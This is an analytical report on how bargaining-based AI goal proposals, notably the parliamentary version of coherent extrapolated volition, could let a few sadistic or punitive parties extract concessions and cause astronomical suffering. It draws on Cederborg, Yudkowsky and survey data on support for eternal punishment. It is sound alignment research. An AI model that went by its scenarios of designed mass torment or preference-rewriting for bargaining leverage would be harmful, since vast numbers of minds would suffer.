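# Sadistic values in a bargain over AI goals, and the risk of astronomical suffering

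## Hypothetical value bargains and suffering risks

A value bargain is a hypothetical negotiation, based on people's values, that sets a powerful AI's goals. Suppose a thousand people are represented in one. The AI can carry out whatever they agree on, and nobody can undo the agreement afterwards. Most of them want things like health, company, interesting work, and a future for their children. One wants the other 999 to suffer, for its own sake. Everyone's values, including this person's, have some influence on the result. How much suffering will the agreement lead to?

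Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argued that if one person in a bargain over an AI's goals wants others to suffer, the result could be suffering on almost any scale. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known proposal for what a very advanced AI should do. A reasonable first guess would be that the bargain produces none of the suffering that person wants, or at most something like a thousandth of it. Whether Cederborg is right depends on the rules of the bargain, especially on what the parties expect to happen if they fail to agree.

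### Why let a bargain decide

Whoever builds a very powerful AI has to give it some goal, and people disagree about what that goal should be. Builders who install their own values decide for everyone else and give their rivals a reason to race them. A majority vote lets 51 percent of people impose whatever they like on the other 49 percent. Obeying people's literal requests is also flawed, because people often ask for things they would not want if they knew more.

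In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to address these worries together. The AI would extrapolate people's wishes, meaning it would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

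Yudkowsky's entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason why people with opposed values would accept this. He compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would like a number halfway between, but both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by sound rules. Similarly, Alice and Bob may expect their considered values to differ and still agree to extrapolate everyone's values, because neither can give Carol a good reason to prefer Alice's values to Bob's. Yudkowsky adds that CEV is far too hard a target for anyone's first powerful AI.

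Agreeing on a procedure doesn't settle what the AI should do when people's extrapolated wishes still conflict. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the AI weigh the strength of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Blocking an outcome would also take less agreement than bringing one about. Under this rule the lone sadist would get nothing, since 999 people strongly oppose the wish and nobody shares it. But before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky demoted the rule to something the AI's starting design might or might not include. The rule also involved no negotiation, since the AI would do the weighing itself.

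### The parliamentary model

The idea of the negotiation came from moral philosophy. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) asked how someone who does not know which moral theory is correct should act. He had been working on the problem with a colleague, Toby Ord, and described their approach as a kind of metaphor. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability that the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the delegates decide.

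Delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Suppose 60 delegates favour one plan and 40 favour another. The 60 believe the rival plan has a 40 percent chance of being chosen, so they have a reason to look for a third plan that both groups can accept. Bostrom gave the example of a person who assigns 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. This person might live selfishly but still donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other decisions in exchange for the donations.

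In 2016 Yudkowsky's Arbital entry applied the model to CEV, replacing theories with people. The model appealed because it protects minorities who care a great deal about one thing. Yudkowsky reasoned that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly opposed it, such as vegans, could use its influence there and prevail without seizing control of the AI. But the mechanism responds to the strength of a wish regardless of its content, so an intense wish to cause suffering counts as much as an equally intense wish to prevent it. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note accepting Cederborg's objection that a few people of the wrong kind could take over the whole bargain if the parties' fallback is a lottery to choose a dictator.

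*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the fullest account of the parliament. It traces the idea to a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006 and sets it out formally for the first time. Newberry and Ord called the imagined lottery proportional chances voting. To show how it encourages compromise, they used the example of Kira, a diner who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates think that only human welfare counts, and they want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty hold that eating pork is always wrong. Only thirty delegates regard the curry as permissible, fewer than for either other dish. Newberry and Ord still expected the curry to win because nobody objects to it strongly, while sixty delegates would bargain hard to remove any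 chance of the pie and ten would bargain just as hard against the linguine.

Drawing one ballot at random gives the same odds as drawing one voter at random and letting that voter decide everything, which voting theorists call random dictator. Newberry and Ord resisted the name because delegates bargain before they vote, so a ballot may carry a compromise. Their objection is fair when talks succeed, but if talks fail, each delegate votes for its own favourite, and the lottery the delegates expect in that case is a random dictator.

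They also conceded that a parliament that takes choices one at a time can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Making a single decision about everything removes the inconsistency but makes that decision enormously complicated. Cederborg therefore examined a version with one vote, in which the delegates choose the next AI to build and everything else follows from that choice.

In a moral parliament, a theory's seats depend on how much credence one person gives it. Someone who finds cruelty abhorrent gives no credence to a theory that favours cruelty, so that theory gets no delegates. A value bargain that covers all of humanity represents people instead of theories, and every living person gets a seat without anyone vetting their values.

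Bargaining continues to attract support as a target for AI. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, an August 2025 post, Tyler John proposed aligning artificial general intelligence to a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". John recommended this as the next-best option for people who cannot install their own values in an AI, or who think it wrong to try. Deep democracy would prevent both a dictatorship and a tyranny of the majority. It would also act as a hedge, because if most possible value lies in a few unusual kinds of thing, a future with room for everyone's values is more likely to contain some of them. The post did not settle on one procedure, and cited bargaining theory and quadratic voting (in which each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last) as attempts at the same ideal. In *Evolutionary debunking and value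 alignment*, Dale and Saad arrived at a parliamentary approach from different arguments, which cast doubt on human values by tracing them to natural selection.

John assured readers that the future would keep room for whatever they value, "no matter what it is". This promise is the scheme's main attraction for people with rare and harmless tastes, but taken literally, it also covers the one sadist in the thousand.

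### The language of bargaining

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies situations in which several parties could all gain from a deal but more than one deal is possible. The parties are usually people. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) applied the theory to moral theories instead, in order to make the parliamentary metaphor precise. They tentatively concluded that at least one rival method handles moral uncertainty better than bargaining does. Their model applies to value bargains with little change.

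A *party* is a person or value system included in the bargain, such as each of the thousand people. A party's *utility* for an outcome is a number that represents how strongly it prefers that outcome to others, based on its choices among gambles. Suppose Ann likes the seaside best and the city least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to the mountains and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the seaside and a 30 percent chance of the city. If the seaside scores 1 and the city 0, the mountains score 0.7. Doubling all of Ann's scores, or adding ten to each, would describe the same preferences equally well.

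Utility in this sense is distinct from happiness or welfare, and the sadist's utility goes up as other people's lives get worse. Because the zero and the unit of each party's scale are arbitrary, the numbers give no way to compare one party's gain with another's loss. Most people would want to say that a sadist's pleasure is trivial beside the agony of 999 others, but a bargaining theorist who uses only these scales cannot make that comparison.

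*Bargaining weight* is a party's influence on which agreement the bargain selects. If weight follows population, each of the thousand has a weight of 0.001, and a bloc of fifty like-minded people has 0.05. A commenter on the Arbital entry listed several defensible alternatives to equal shares for everyone now alive, including weight according to present influence in the world and equal weight for every human who has ever lived. The same commenter doubted that abundance would make the question moot. It might for people who only want to live happy, normal lives, but many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world, such as a wish that others suffer, and those preferences can conflict however rich everyone is.

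The *disagreement point* is the outcome each party gets if there is no deal. If the sale of a house falls through, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, the disagreement point rules out any agreement that would leave some party worse off than no agreement would, and it gives more bargaining power to parties who have little to gain from a deal. Unlike a house sale, a value bargain takes place only in a calculation, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed, and the designer must choose the disagreement point. It could be a random dictator, or a world in which the AI does nothing.

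A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by their own preferences. If Ann cannot use her concert ticket and Ben buys it at a price that suits them both, the sale is a Pareto improvement. Releasing a man from a torture chamber is not a Pareto improvement if any party to the bargain wants him to stay there.

### Suffering risks

The same problem can arise without a large population or a powerful machine. A reviewer of Cederborg's essay suggested a version in which five people, one of them a sadist, have two goods to share out, cake and spanking. A bad settlement of that sort is an injustice among five people, but it could be a suffering risk, or s-risk, if it involved an AI that commands the resources of many star systems. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth.

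The idea goes back to Brian Tomasik, whose *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) argued that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in charge, for instance through vast computer simulations of creatures that can feel pain. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term, defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where significant means relative to expected future suffering. Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) gave a more concrete test, requiring that the suffering be severe and that its total far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. The two definitions can give different results, because in a very large future, an amount of suffering far greater than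 Earth's total so far might still be small relative to what one expected. This report follows Daniel's definition.

Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* lists two organisations that focus mainly on s-risks, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group formerly called the Foundational Research Institute. Nobody knows how likely s-risks are, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and the answer depends partly on how they are defined.

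Most of this literature is not about sadists. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes s-risks that are side effects of other projects, those that an agent causes on purpose, and those that occur without anyone's doing. Daniel thought evil intent was only a tiny part of the worry, and that humans were very unlikely to build an AI with suffering as one of its final goals. A value bargain might lead them to do so without any evil intent of their own. If designers who wanted only to be fair gave every person's values a share in the AI's goal, part of that goal would be somebody's wish for suffering.

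People who worry about s-risks have tended to favour bargaining, which is also awkward. Tomasik urged those who care most about suffering to drop their opposition to space settlement in exchange for safeguards. Althaus and Gloor also recommended cooperation, and observed that under a parliamentary model of moral uncertainty, reducing suffering should win many votes. They were thinking of compromise between people who want a great future and people who want to prevent a terrible one, and neither group wants suffering.

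Scale matters because a small fraction of a very large quantity is still large. Tomasik points out that life on a planet captures only a tiny part of its star's energy, and a civilisation that harvested more could run vastly more minds than biology ever has. AI could make such projects possible by doing complex work that spreads as fast as its code can be copied. DiGiovanni adds that an AI with fixed goals has a strong incentive to keep them fixed, so an initial mistake might last as long as the AI does.

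A future can therefore be overwhelmingly good and still contain an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. About one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but the unhappy beings would outnumber the present human population by more than a million billion to one. If a party had a thousandth of the weight in a value bargain and received a thousandth of a galaxy to use as it liked, it would have many millions of stars.

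## How a few punishers could dominate the bargain

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a thought experiment in which every person has a delegate in a parliament, and a single vote decides which AI to build next. Cederborg generously assumes that the AI correctly works out what each person would want on reflection and that each delegate represents its person perfectly. If the outcome is terrible even then, better extrapolation won't fix it.

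A small group in this population, the fanatics, regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as it can. They hold this as a moral view, much as some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, and they would hold it even if it gained them nothing. They most want what Cederborg calls the maximum punishment, but they would give up a small chance of it for a large chance of a lesser punishment.

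### Bargaining under an imaginary lottery

Suppose the fanatics are 1 percent of the population, and all the heretics most want the same good world, in which nobody punishes them. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery among the ballots will decide the matter, so the heretics' delegates expect failed talks to mean a 99 percent chance of the good world and a 1 percent chance of the maximum punishment.

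The heretics' delegates can remove the 1 percent chance of the maximum punishment only by persuading the fanatics' delegates to vote for something else, and the fanatics won't vote for a world in which heretics go free. So the heretics' delegates look for a lesser punishment that they prefer to the lottery. If the maximum punishment scores 0 for a heretic and the good world scores 1, the lottery scores 0.99, and the heretics will accept anything that scores higher. Even a horrible outcome can score higher if the maximum punishment is far worse. For example, if the maximum punishment is a million times as far below the good world as the lesser one is, the lesser one scores 0.999999. The parliament has no other measure of the heretics' preferences, so it treats the lesser punishment as almost as good for them as the good world.

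All the delegates then vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins without a lottery. The heretics accepted it to avoid a risk that existed only in the negotiating rules. Since the option with the most votes wins, they could have had the good world by voting for it.

In Cederborg's account, the only limit on the lesser punishment is that a clever AI must be able to think of something far worse. For example, the AI might create 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designed so that this particular heretic cares about them as much as possible. It would then subject each mind to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years, for a total of 10<sup>30</sup> years of torment per heretic. If 1 percent were fanatics, the heretics' delegates would still vote for this punishment if the maximum punishment were more than a hundred times as far below the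 good world as this one. If one in a thousand were fanatics, the factor would be a thousand.

Telling the delegates the truth about the vote would stop this mechanism from working, but it would also let any majority do as it pleased. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg imagines a 51 percent majority who agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. An AI that always obeys the majority would do it, however weak the wish. The imaginary lottery that gives the 1 percent their power would also protect the 49 percent, because ignoring them would carry a risk and the majority would back down at once.

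The fanatics must also be willing to settle. Suppose a fanatic scores the maximum punishment 1 and the good world 0, so that the lottery is worth 0.01 and the fanatic will accept only a deal that scores higher. If the fanatics' preferences were the exact reverse of the heretics', anything above 0.99 for a heretic would be below 0.01 for a fanatic, and no deal could satisfy both. Without a deal, everyone would vote for their favourite and the heretics would win outright. The argument therefore works only if the fanatics get real satisfaction from a lesser punishment or also want something else, such as resources for themselves. Cederborg assumes the first. That seems plausible for someone whose main conviction is that the guilty must not escape, and less so for someone who only wants as much misery as possible.

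### Why worse wishes bring more power

Cederborg's 2025 essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* restates the point with one man, Bill, who believes that every other human deserves to suffer. The others must offer Bill something to stop him from voting to make them suffer. The worse the harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for, because the others have more to fear. Kind people get no such advantage, since nobody needs to offer them anything to stop them from doing good.

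The same rule can shift power within a movement. In a comment on the 2023 essay, Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose the suffering of any sentient being. Todd is sincere, but Jeff mostly wants other people to have the right morality, and assumes they would protect animals if they knew the facts. When he learns that many fully informed people would still choose to eat meat, he decides they deserve punishment. Although the two men are almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary politics, Jeff alone would have far more power in the parliament than a large number of Todds. Yudkowsky had hoped this kind of bargain would let a small group of vegans protect animals, but the vegans with the most influence would be the ones who wanted to punish everyone else.

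Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in the 2023 note in Arbital. Suppose 1 percent of people would genuinely prefer to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. Score heaven 1, nothing 0 and hell −100. For everyone else, a lottery to choose a dictator is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing. A person with these scores is indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 1 in 101 chance of hell and a 100 in 101 chance of heaven. A 1 percent chance of hell is slightly more than 1 in 101, so the person would choose nothing. The calculation also assumes that everyone in the other 99 percent would create a heaven for everybody if they were dictator. If some of them would do worse, the lottery is worth even less.

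The 99 percent would therefore rather let the 1 percent use all the resources in the universe than face the lottery, as long as the 1 percent created no hell. In Yudkowsky's words, the 1 percent "can steal the entire future". The figures 1 percent and 100 make the lottery worth close to nothing, but the 1 percent would have some power even if hell were less bad, and their power grows steadily as hell gets worse.

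| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Value of the lottery to the other 99 percent | What they would accept to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | A future slightly less good than heaven |
| 50 | 0.49 | A future about half as good as heaven |
| 99 | 0 | Nothing at all |
| 100 | −0.01 | Something slightly worse than nothing |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | Something nine times as bad as heaven is good |

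The table gives the worst deal that the 99 percent would accept. Whether they would get a better one depends on the bargaining solution.

Yudkowsky traces the problem to negative skew. With the same resources, an opponent might lower someone's utility by 100 while a friend could raise it by at most 1. He calls the people who exploit this *spoilants*. A spoilant may want to reverse other people's preferences, or may feel no malice and want something that happens to be about the worst thing for everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this was more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV.

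### The argument in four premises

Rejecting one baseline does not answer the broader argument, which applies to other value bargains as well. It has four premises.

1. Some people want others to suffer for its own sake, and some of them would still want it after extrapolation.
2. A value bargain gives these preferences weight.
3. Suffering is cheap to create, in the sense that a given amount of resources can make lives far worse than it can make them better.
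4. The bargaining solution sets no independent floor. It protects people only down to the disagreement point, however bad that point is.

If all four hold, even a small bargaining weight for sadistic preferences could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale.

A commenter on the 2023 essay disputed two of the premises. The commenter thought that probably nobody would endorse eternal torture after careful reflection, which would defeat the first premise. The commenter also challenged the third, suggesting without much confidence that people might design future minds to feel happiness about as strongly as suffering, even though evolved creatures can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves.

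The same commenter thought true fanatics were too rare for their votes to matter much. Rarity does reduce their influence, but only in proportion to how rare they are. If one person in a thousand is a punisher, the lottery has negative expected value for the others once hell is more than 999 times as bad as heaven is good. With a single punisher among eight billion people, that threshold rises to about eight billion. Cederborg replied that whatever the population, the largest bonus would go to the people most determined to hurt others. This is right about who gets the largest bonus, but its size still depends on how many such people there are and how bad an outcome they could cause.

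### Two routes to disaster

The four premises can lead to astronomical suffering in two ways. In the first, the sadist gets a share of the future's resources and uses it to create suffering, without anyone else having to give in to anything. If creating suffering takes few resources, even a thousandth of the total could produce an enormous amount of it. The other parties would object strongly if they were the victims, but the sadist might be content to create and torture new minds, which have no delegates in the bargain.

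This could happen even without a random-dictator baseline. Suppose the AI does nothing if the parties fail to agree. An agreement that gives 99.9 percent of the resources to good purposes and 0.1 percent to torture could leave the parties who don't want torture far better off than no agreement would. They would accept it unless they cared enough about the victims to bargain for their protection.

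The second route depends on a bad fallback. The others make concessions because they fear what will happen if talks fail. They may give up resources. In another of Cederborg's variants, a man named Steve wants everyone else punished but will settle for a bonus that hurts nobody, such as extra influence over what happens to distant galaxies. The more hateful Steve is, the bigger his bonus. If he uses the galaxies harmlessly, the outcome is unfair but isn't an s-risk. If the punishers won't settle for resources, the others may have to accept some suffering themselves, as the heretics do when they vote for the lesser punishment.

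The other delegates may also protect their own people by agreeing to let someone else suffer. Cederborg supposes that half the heretics are willing to convert to the fanatics' beliefs and half are not. The fanatics agree to spare the first half if they convert. The AI will hurt the second half as much as possible within certain limits, for example on the kinds of minds it may create and torture. The delegates of the willing half vote for this because it is their only way to remove the threat to their own people. If fanatics make up 1 percent, the coalition would hold 50.5 percent of the votes. Cederborg treats this as the outcome of the talks, though the heretics who refuse to convert would have good reason to make a counter-offer.

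### Why refusing to give in does not help

The fanatics can look like blackmailers, and the standard advice is to refuse blackmail. One commenter on the 2023 essay argued that a well-designed CEV should make such threats fail and leave nobody anything to gain by trying to harm others.

Refusing to give in works against strategic threats. A man who threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays him wants the money, not a fire, which would take effort and might send him to prison. If he knows that the owner never pays, he has no reason to make the threat or carry it out. But an arsonist who loves fires would burn the shop anyway, because the owner's refusal to pay gives him no reason to stop.

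Cederborg's fanatics are like the arsonist. Their delegates would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody offered them a concession, because it is what the fanatics want most, just as every other delegate votes for what its own side wants. A policy of ignoring threats doesn't apply, because the fanatics make no threat. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in his Arbital note, where he counts only people who genuinely prefer the harm, "not as a negotiating tactic". Because the delegates are assumed to be perfect, nobody can gain by pretending to be a fanatic, but the heretics also can't hope that the fanatics are bluffing.

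The commenter also suggested letting people ask the AI to delete all knowledge of them from other people's minds, so that nobody could wish harm on them in particular. Cederborg answered that the fanatics want every heretic punished, including any they have never heard of. They believe that an AI that let heretics escape would be unethical, and they would still believe this after forgetting individual heretics.

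### Whether the argument needs enormous numbers

Some readers of the 2023 essay focused on its figure of 10<sup>15</sup> years of torture, which is hard to take seriously. A reviewer suggested a case in which five people, one of them a sadist, must share out cake and spanking, to show that the problem also exists at small scales.

The reviewer gave no numbers, but they can be worked out. If talks fail, a lottery picks one of the five to decide for everybody. Any of the four ordinary people would share out cake, while the sadist would spank the other four. Each of the four has an 80 percent chance of cake and a 20 percent chance of a spanking. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good, they would rather have neither than face the lottery, so they would let the sadist take all the cake in return for leaving them alone.

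Now suppose the sadist doesn't care for cake, and a spanking is ten times as bad as the cake is good. The lottery is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to each of the four. A single slap, exactly as bad as the cake is good, is worth −1, so the four would agree to go without cake and be slapped, even though they are a majority and want cake and no violence. The sadist will agree too if he prefers slapping them for sure to a one-in-five chance of giving the full spanking.

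The commenter who wanted CEV to defeat threats also called the argument a type of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger gets someone's money by describing a reward or harm so large that even a minuscule probability of it seems to justify paying. The commenter argued that human preferences are bounded, so the two punishments would score about equally badly and the heretics would have no reason to accept one to avoid the other. Cederborg replied that one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not a minuscule probability. Cederborg conceded that the heretics would refuse if the lesser punishment were already close to the worst possible score, but didn't expect it to be, because that punishment consists of things a human can comprehend and the worst possible one is whatever a far more intelligent AI could devise to horrify each particular heretic.

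The objection still has some force. Suppose nothing can be more than 100 times as bad for a person as heaven is good. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, 1 percent of punishers could then push the others no lower than −0.01, barely worse than nothing. A limit like this would rule out Cederborg's example if the heretics judged 10<sup>30</sup> years of torment to be much worse than −0.01, but the punishers could still take everything else.

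### Whether anyone would build such an AI

Many people doubt that any real AI will have a value bargain as its goal. A commenter on the 2025 essay expected the first very capable AIs to follow instructions, which is easier to achieve than aligning an AI with everyone's values. An AI's builders would also rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Another commenter, on the 2023 essay, pointed out that powerful states will accept a deal about AI only if it suits them better than acting alone, and doubted that they would accept this one.

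Cederborg accepts much of this, and thinks the parliamentary version of CEV will probably not be adopted now that its flaw is public, since few governments or voters would choose a procedure that gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), which Cederborg wrote with Chi, says that Yudkowsky's note removed most of the risk from this particular proposal. The note appears in the entry that describes CEV, which anyone who tried to implement CEV would presumably read.

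Cederborg is concerned about proposals whose flaws nobody has noticed yet. Yudkowsky's note came seven years after the 2016 Arbital entry. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* mentions another AI proposal, from 2023, with similar negotiating rules and related problems. Tyler John's 2025 argument for deep democracy shows that people still find the general idea attractive.

An AI that follows instructions would not settle the matter either. The Arbital entry recommends starting with a limited AI that carries out specific tasks, and treats CEV as something a project could agree to attempt afterwards. An instruction-following AI could therefore be a step towards a value bargain. It might help people find a better goal first, but it could not simply work out "what we want" for them. Cederborg and Chi argue that the phrase has no definite meaning until someone decides how to handle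 people's disagreements when they also disagree about how to resolve them. The parliament's negotiating rules are one way to handle those disagreements.

People who controlled such an AI might also feel pressure to move on quickly. Cederborg and Chi imagine a coalition of rival governments that has used a limited AI to shut down all competing projects. In principle, its members could take as long as they liked. But one government might face an election it expected to lose, or the members might fear that the coalition would soon fall apart, and they might decide to launch an AI with whatever goal seemed best at the time. Cederborg and Chi think that if someone had found the flaw in that goal by then, a precise explanation of how it would lead to a horrific outcome could still make some of them hesitate.

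## Sadistic, spiteful and punitive preferences, and whether they survive reflection

Cederborg's thought experiment assumes that some people want others to suffer and would still want it however much they learned. Real people's motives are harder to judge, because most cruelty serves some further purpose, such as money, safety or the respect of friends. Someone who is cruel for money no longer needs to be cruel once an AI can supply the money. The argument only works if some people want suffering for its own sake and would still want it after extrapolation.

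### Three kinds of preference

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering", at least in some context. A sadist in this sense wants suffering for its own sake but need not enjoy it, which makes the definition broader than the everyday one. It is also narrower, because it excludes a lot of behaviour that only looks sadistic. For example, someone may go to a bullfight only to admire the matador, and would like it just as much if it looked the same but the bull felt no pain.

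Buhler's companion post, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, takes its definition of spite from Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023). An agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Frustrating someone's preferences usually makes them suffer, but not always. Suppose a novelist wants people to read her books after her death, and an enemy burns the manuscripts the day after her funeral. This frustrates her wish without causing her any suffering, so it would satisfy a purely spiteful enemy, but a pure sadist would have no reason to do it. Buhler compares the difference to the one between hedonistic utilitarians, who want people to feel good, and preference utilitarians, who want people to get what they want. Sadism and spite are the respective opposites of these aims.

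A punitive preference is a wish that people suffer if they deserve it. Buhler counts it as a conditional form of sadism. The condition can cover only a few murderers or everyone who rejects the true faith.

Many actual cases are mixed. Buhler gives the example of a person who makes a show of eating meat in front of a vegetarian and enjoys the vegetarian's distress. This person frustrates the vegetarian's principles, but does so because it hurts them. Questionnaire studies also find that people who score high on sadism tend to score high on spite.

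### Hard cases

A judge might think that a murderer deserves twenty miserable years, yet get no pleasure from imposing them. If the judge only wants to deter other murderers, the preference isn't punitive in the sense used here, because the judge would accept a painless method that worked equally well. If the judge would still want the murderer to suffer even if this deterred and protected nobody, the preference is punitive, and on Buhler's definition it is sadistic. Many readers will object to that word. David Althaus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. The definition therefore covers a large share of humanity. It is still suitable for analysing a value bargain, because the outcome depends on what each party wants to happen. The judge's delegate and a gleeful torturer's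 delegate would both ask for suffering, though perhaps in very different amounts.

Some sadists can enjoy hurting a victim who consents. They are sadistic but not spiteful, since they frustrate nobody's wishes. Among people alive today they do little harm, because willing partners are scarce and can withdraw consent. Consent would protect less if an AI could create new minds, since somebody could order minds that agree to anything.

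A chess player may want her rival to fail without wanting her to suffer. If she wants the rival to lose only so that she can win the title, she is neither spiteful nor sadistic. If she would still want the rival to lose after she herself had retired and had nothing at stake, she is spiteful. In a chess player this wish is fairly harmless, and Buhler notes that some spite may even be desirable, because it can stop others from systematically bullying an agent. But a powerful AI with the goal of frustrating everything the rival wants would probably make her suffer too, whether or not the chess player wanted that, because few preferences are as strong as the preference not to be in pain.

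A man who threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays is neither sadistic nor spiteful if he only wants the money. But a willingness to harm that starts as a strategy can become a preference for harm. Buhler suggests that humans evolved a desire for revenge because it made them harder to exploit. Such a desire would then persist even where it has no strategic use. The change might also be deliberate. Althaus and colleagues mention a worry, discussed by MacAskill and Wiblin, that agents could rewrite their own preferences to value suffering in order to strengthen their bargaining position. The perfect delegates in Cederborg's parliament would detect a bluff, but an agent that had rewritten its preferences would actually value suffering.

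### Questionnaires, trolls and revenge

Psychologists who measure sadism with questionnaires have trouble separating it from attitudes and behavior that resemble it. One standard scale includes the statement that watching a fist fight is exciting, and another asks about humiliating people to keep them in line. A boxing fan could agree with the first and a drill sergeant with the second without wanting anyone to suffer. Buhler puts more weight on blunter statements, such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment", and reports that a substantial number of respondents in various surveys agreed with them.

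Behaviour can be better evidence of sadism when it brings no other benefit. Some internet users send flashing images to people with epilepsy in the hope of causing a seizure. Players known as griefers spend their time ruining online games for strangers. Children torment their siblings at home, with no audience to impress. It is hard to explain all of this unless the victim's distress is part of the attraction. Psychologists call the milder, more common forms everyday sadism.

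The evidence about revenge is firmer. A 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which Buhler quotes, found that people deciding how severely to punish an offender pay more attention to whether the punishment fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. In economic games, players take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, and most of this punishment would make no sense if deterrence were the only motive. People say that they punish in order to deter, but Jackson and colleagues consider this largely a justification they think of afterwards.

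These results make it hard to deny that people sometimes want others to be worse off for no further reason. They are much weaker evidence about what anyone would want from a superintelligent AI. A player who takes a partner's money in a laboratory game has shown a wish to make the partner poorer, but the motive may be spite, a sense of fairness, or a habit learned in ordinary life, where people usually meet again. Nobody in such a game suffers much. A troll who spends ten minutes upsetting a stranger hasn't shown what he would ask for if he could have anything. He might want vastly more of the same, or he might soon lose interest.

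### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues asked about the extreme case directly. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, gave a plausible age, reported answering with complete honesty and gave roughly consistent percentages. For example, they excluded anyone who said that 80 percent of people deserve extremely happy lives and later that 60 percent deserve unbearable pain forever.

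Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever; that we should have a system that "makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever"; and that they would create such a system if they could. Because people agree with all sorts of things in surveys, Althaus and colleagues counted only those who also chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1 percent of all people deserve it.

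| Statement, counting only participants with matching answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system of unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Neither religion nor a taste for cruelty explains all of this. Most people in the Chinese sample were atheists or agnostics, and support for creating hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with a standard measure of sadism (1 would be a perfect correlation). That measure contains no statements about people deserving to suffer, so the weak correlation suggests that many supporters are motivated more by a belief that people deserve punishment than by enjoyment of their suffering. Support correlated somewhat more strongly, between 0.26 and 0.37, with agreement with statements typical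 of ideological fanaticism. The strongest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree.

There are good reasons to discount the figures. The samples came from online panels that don't represent their countries, and Althaus and colleagues suspect that some respondents rushed to earn more per hour and read each question as asking whether they were for or against evil people. In Pakistan, only 13 percent of participants met the inclusion criteria. Of those, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent agreed and also chose "Forever", and fewer than 11 percent gave all the matching answers. The share fell so steeply with each added question that another might have lowered it further. However, stricter inclusion criteria, which left 748 people, produced similar but slightly less punitive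 results.

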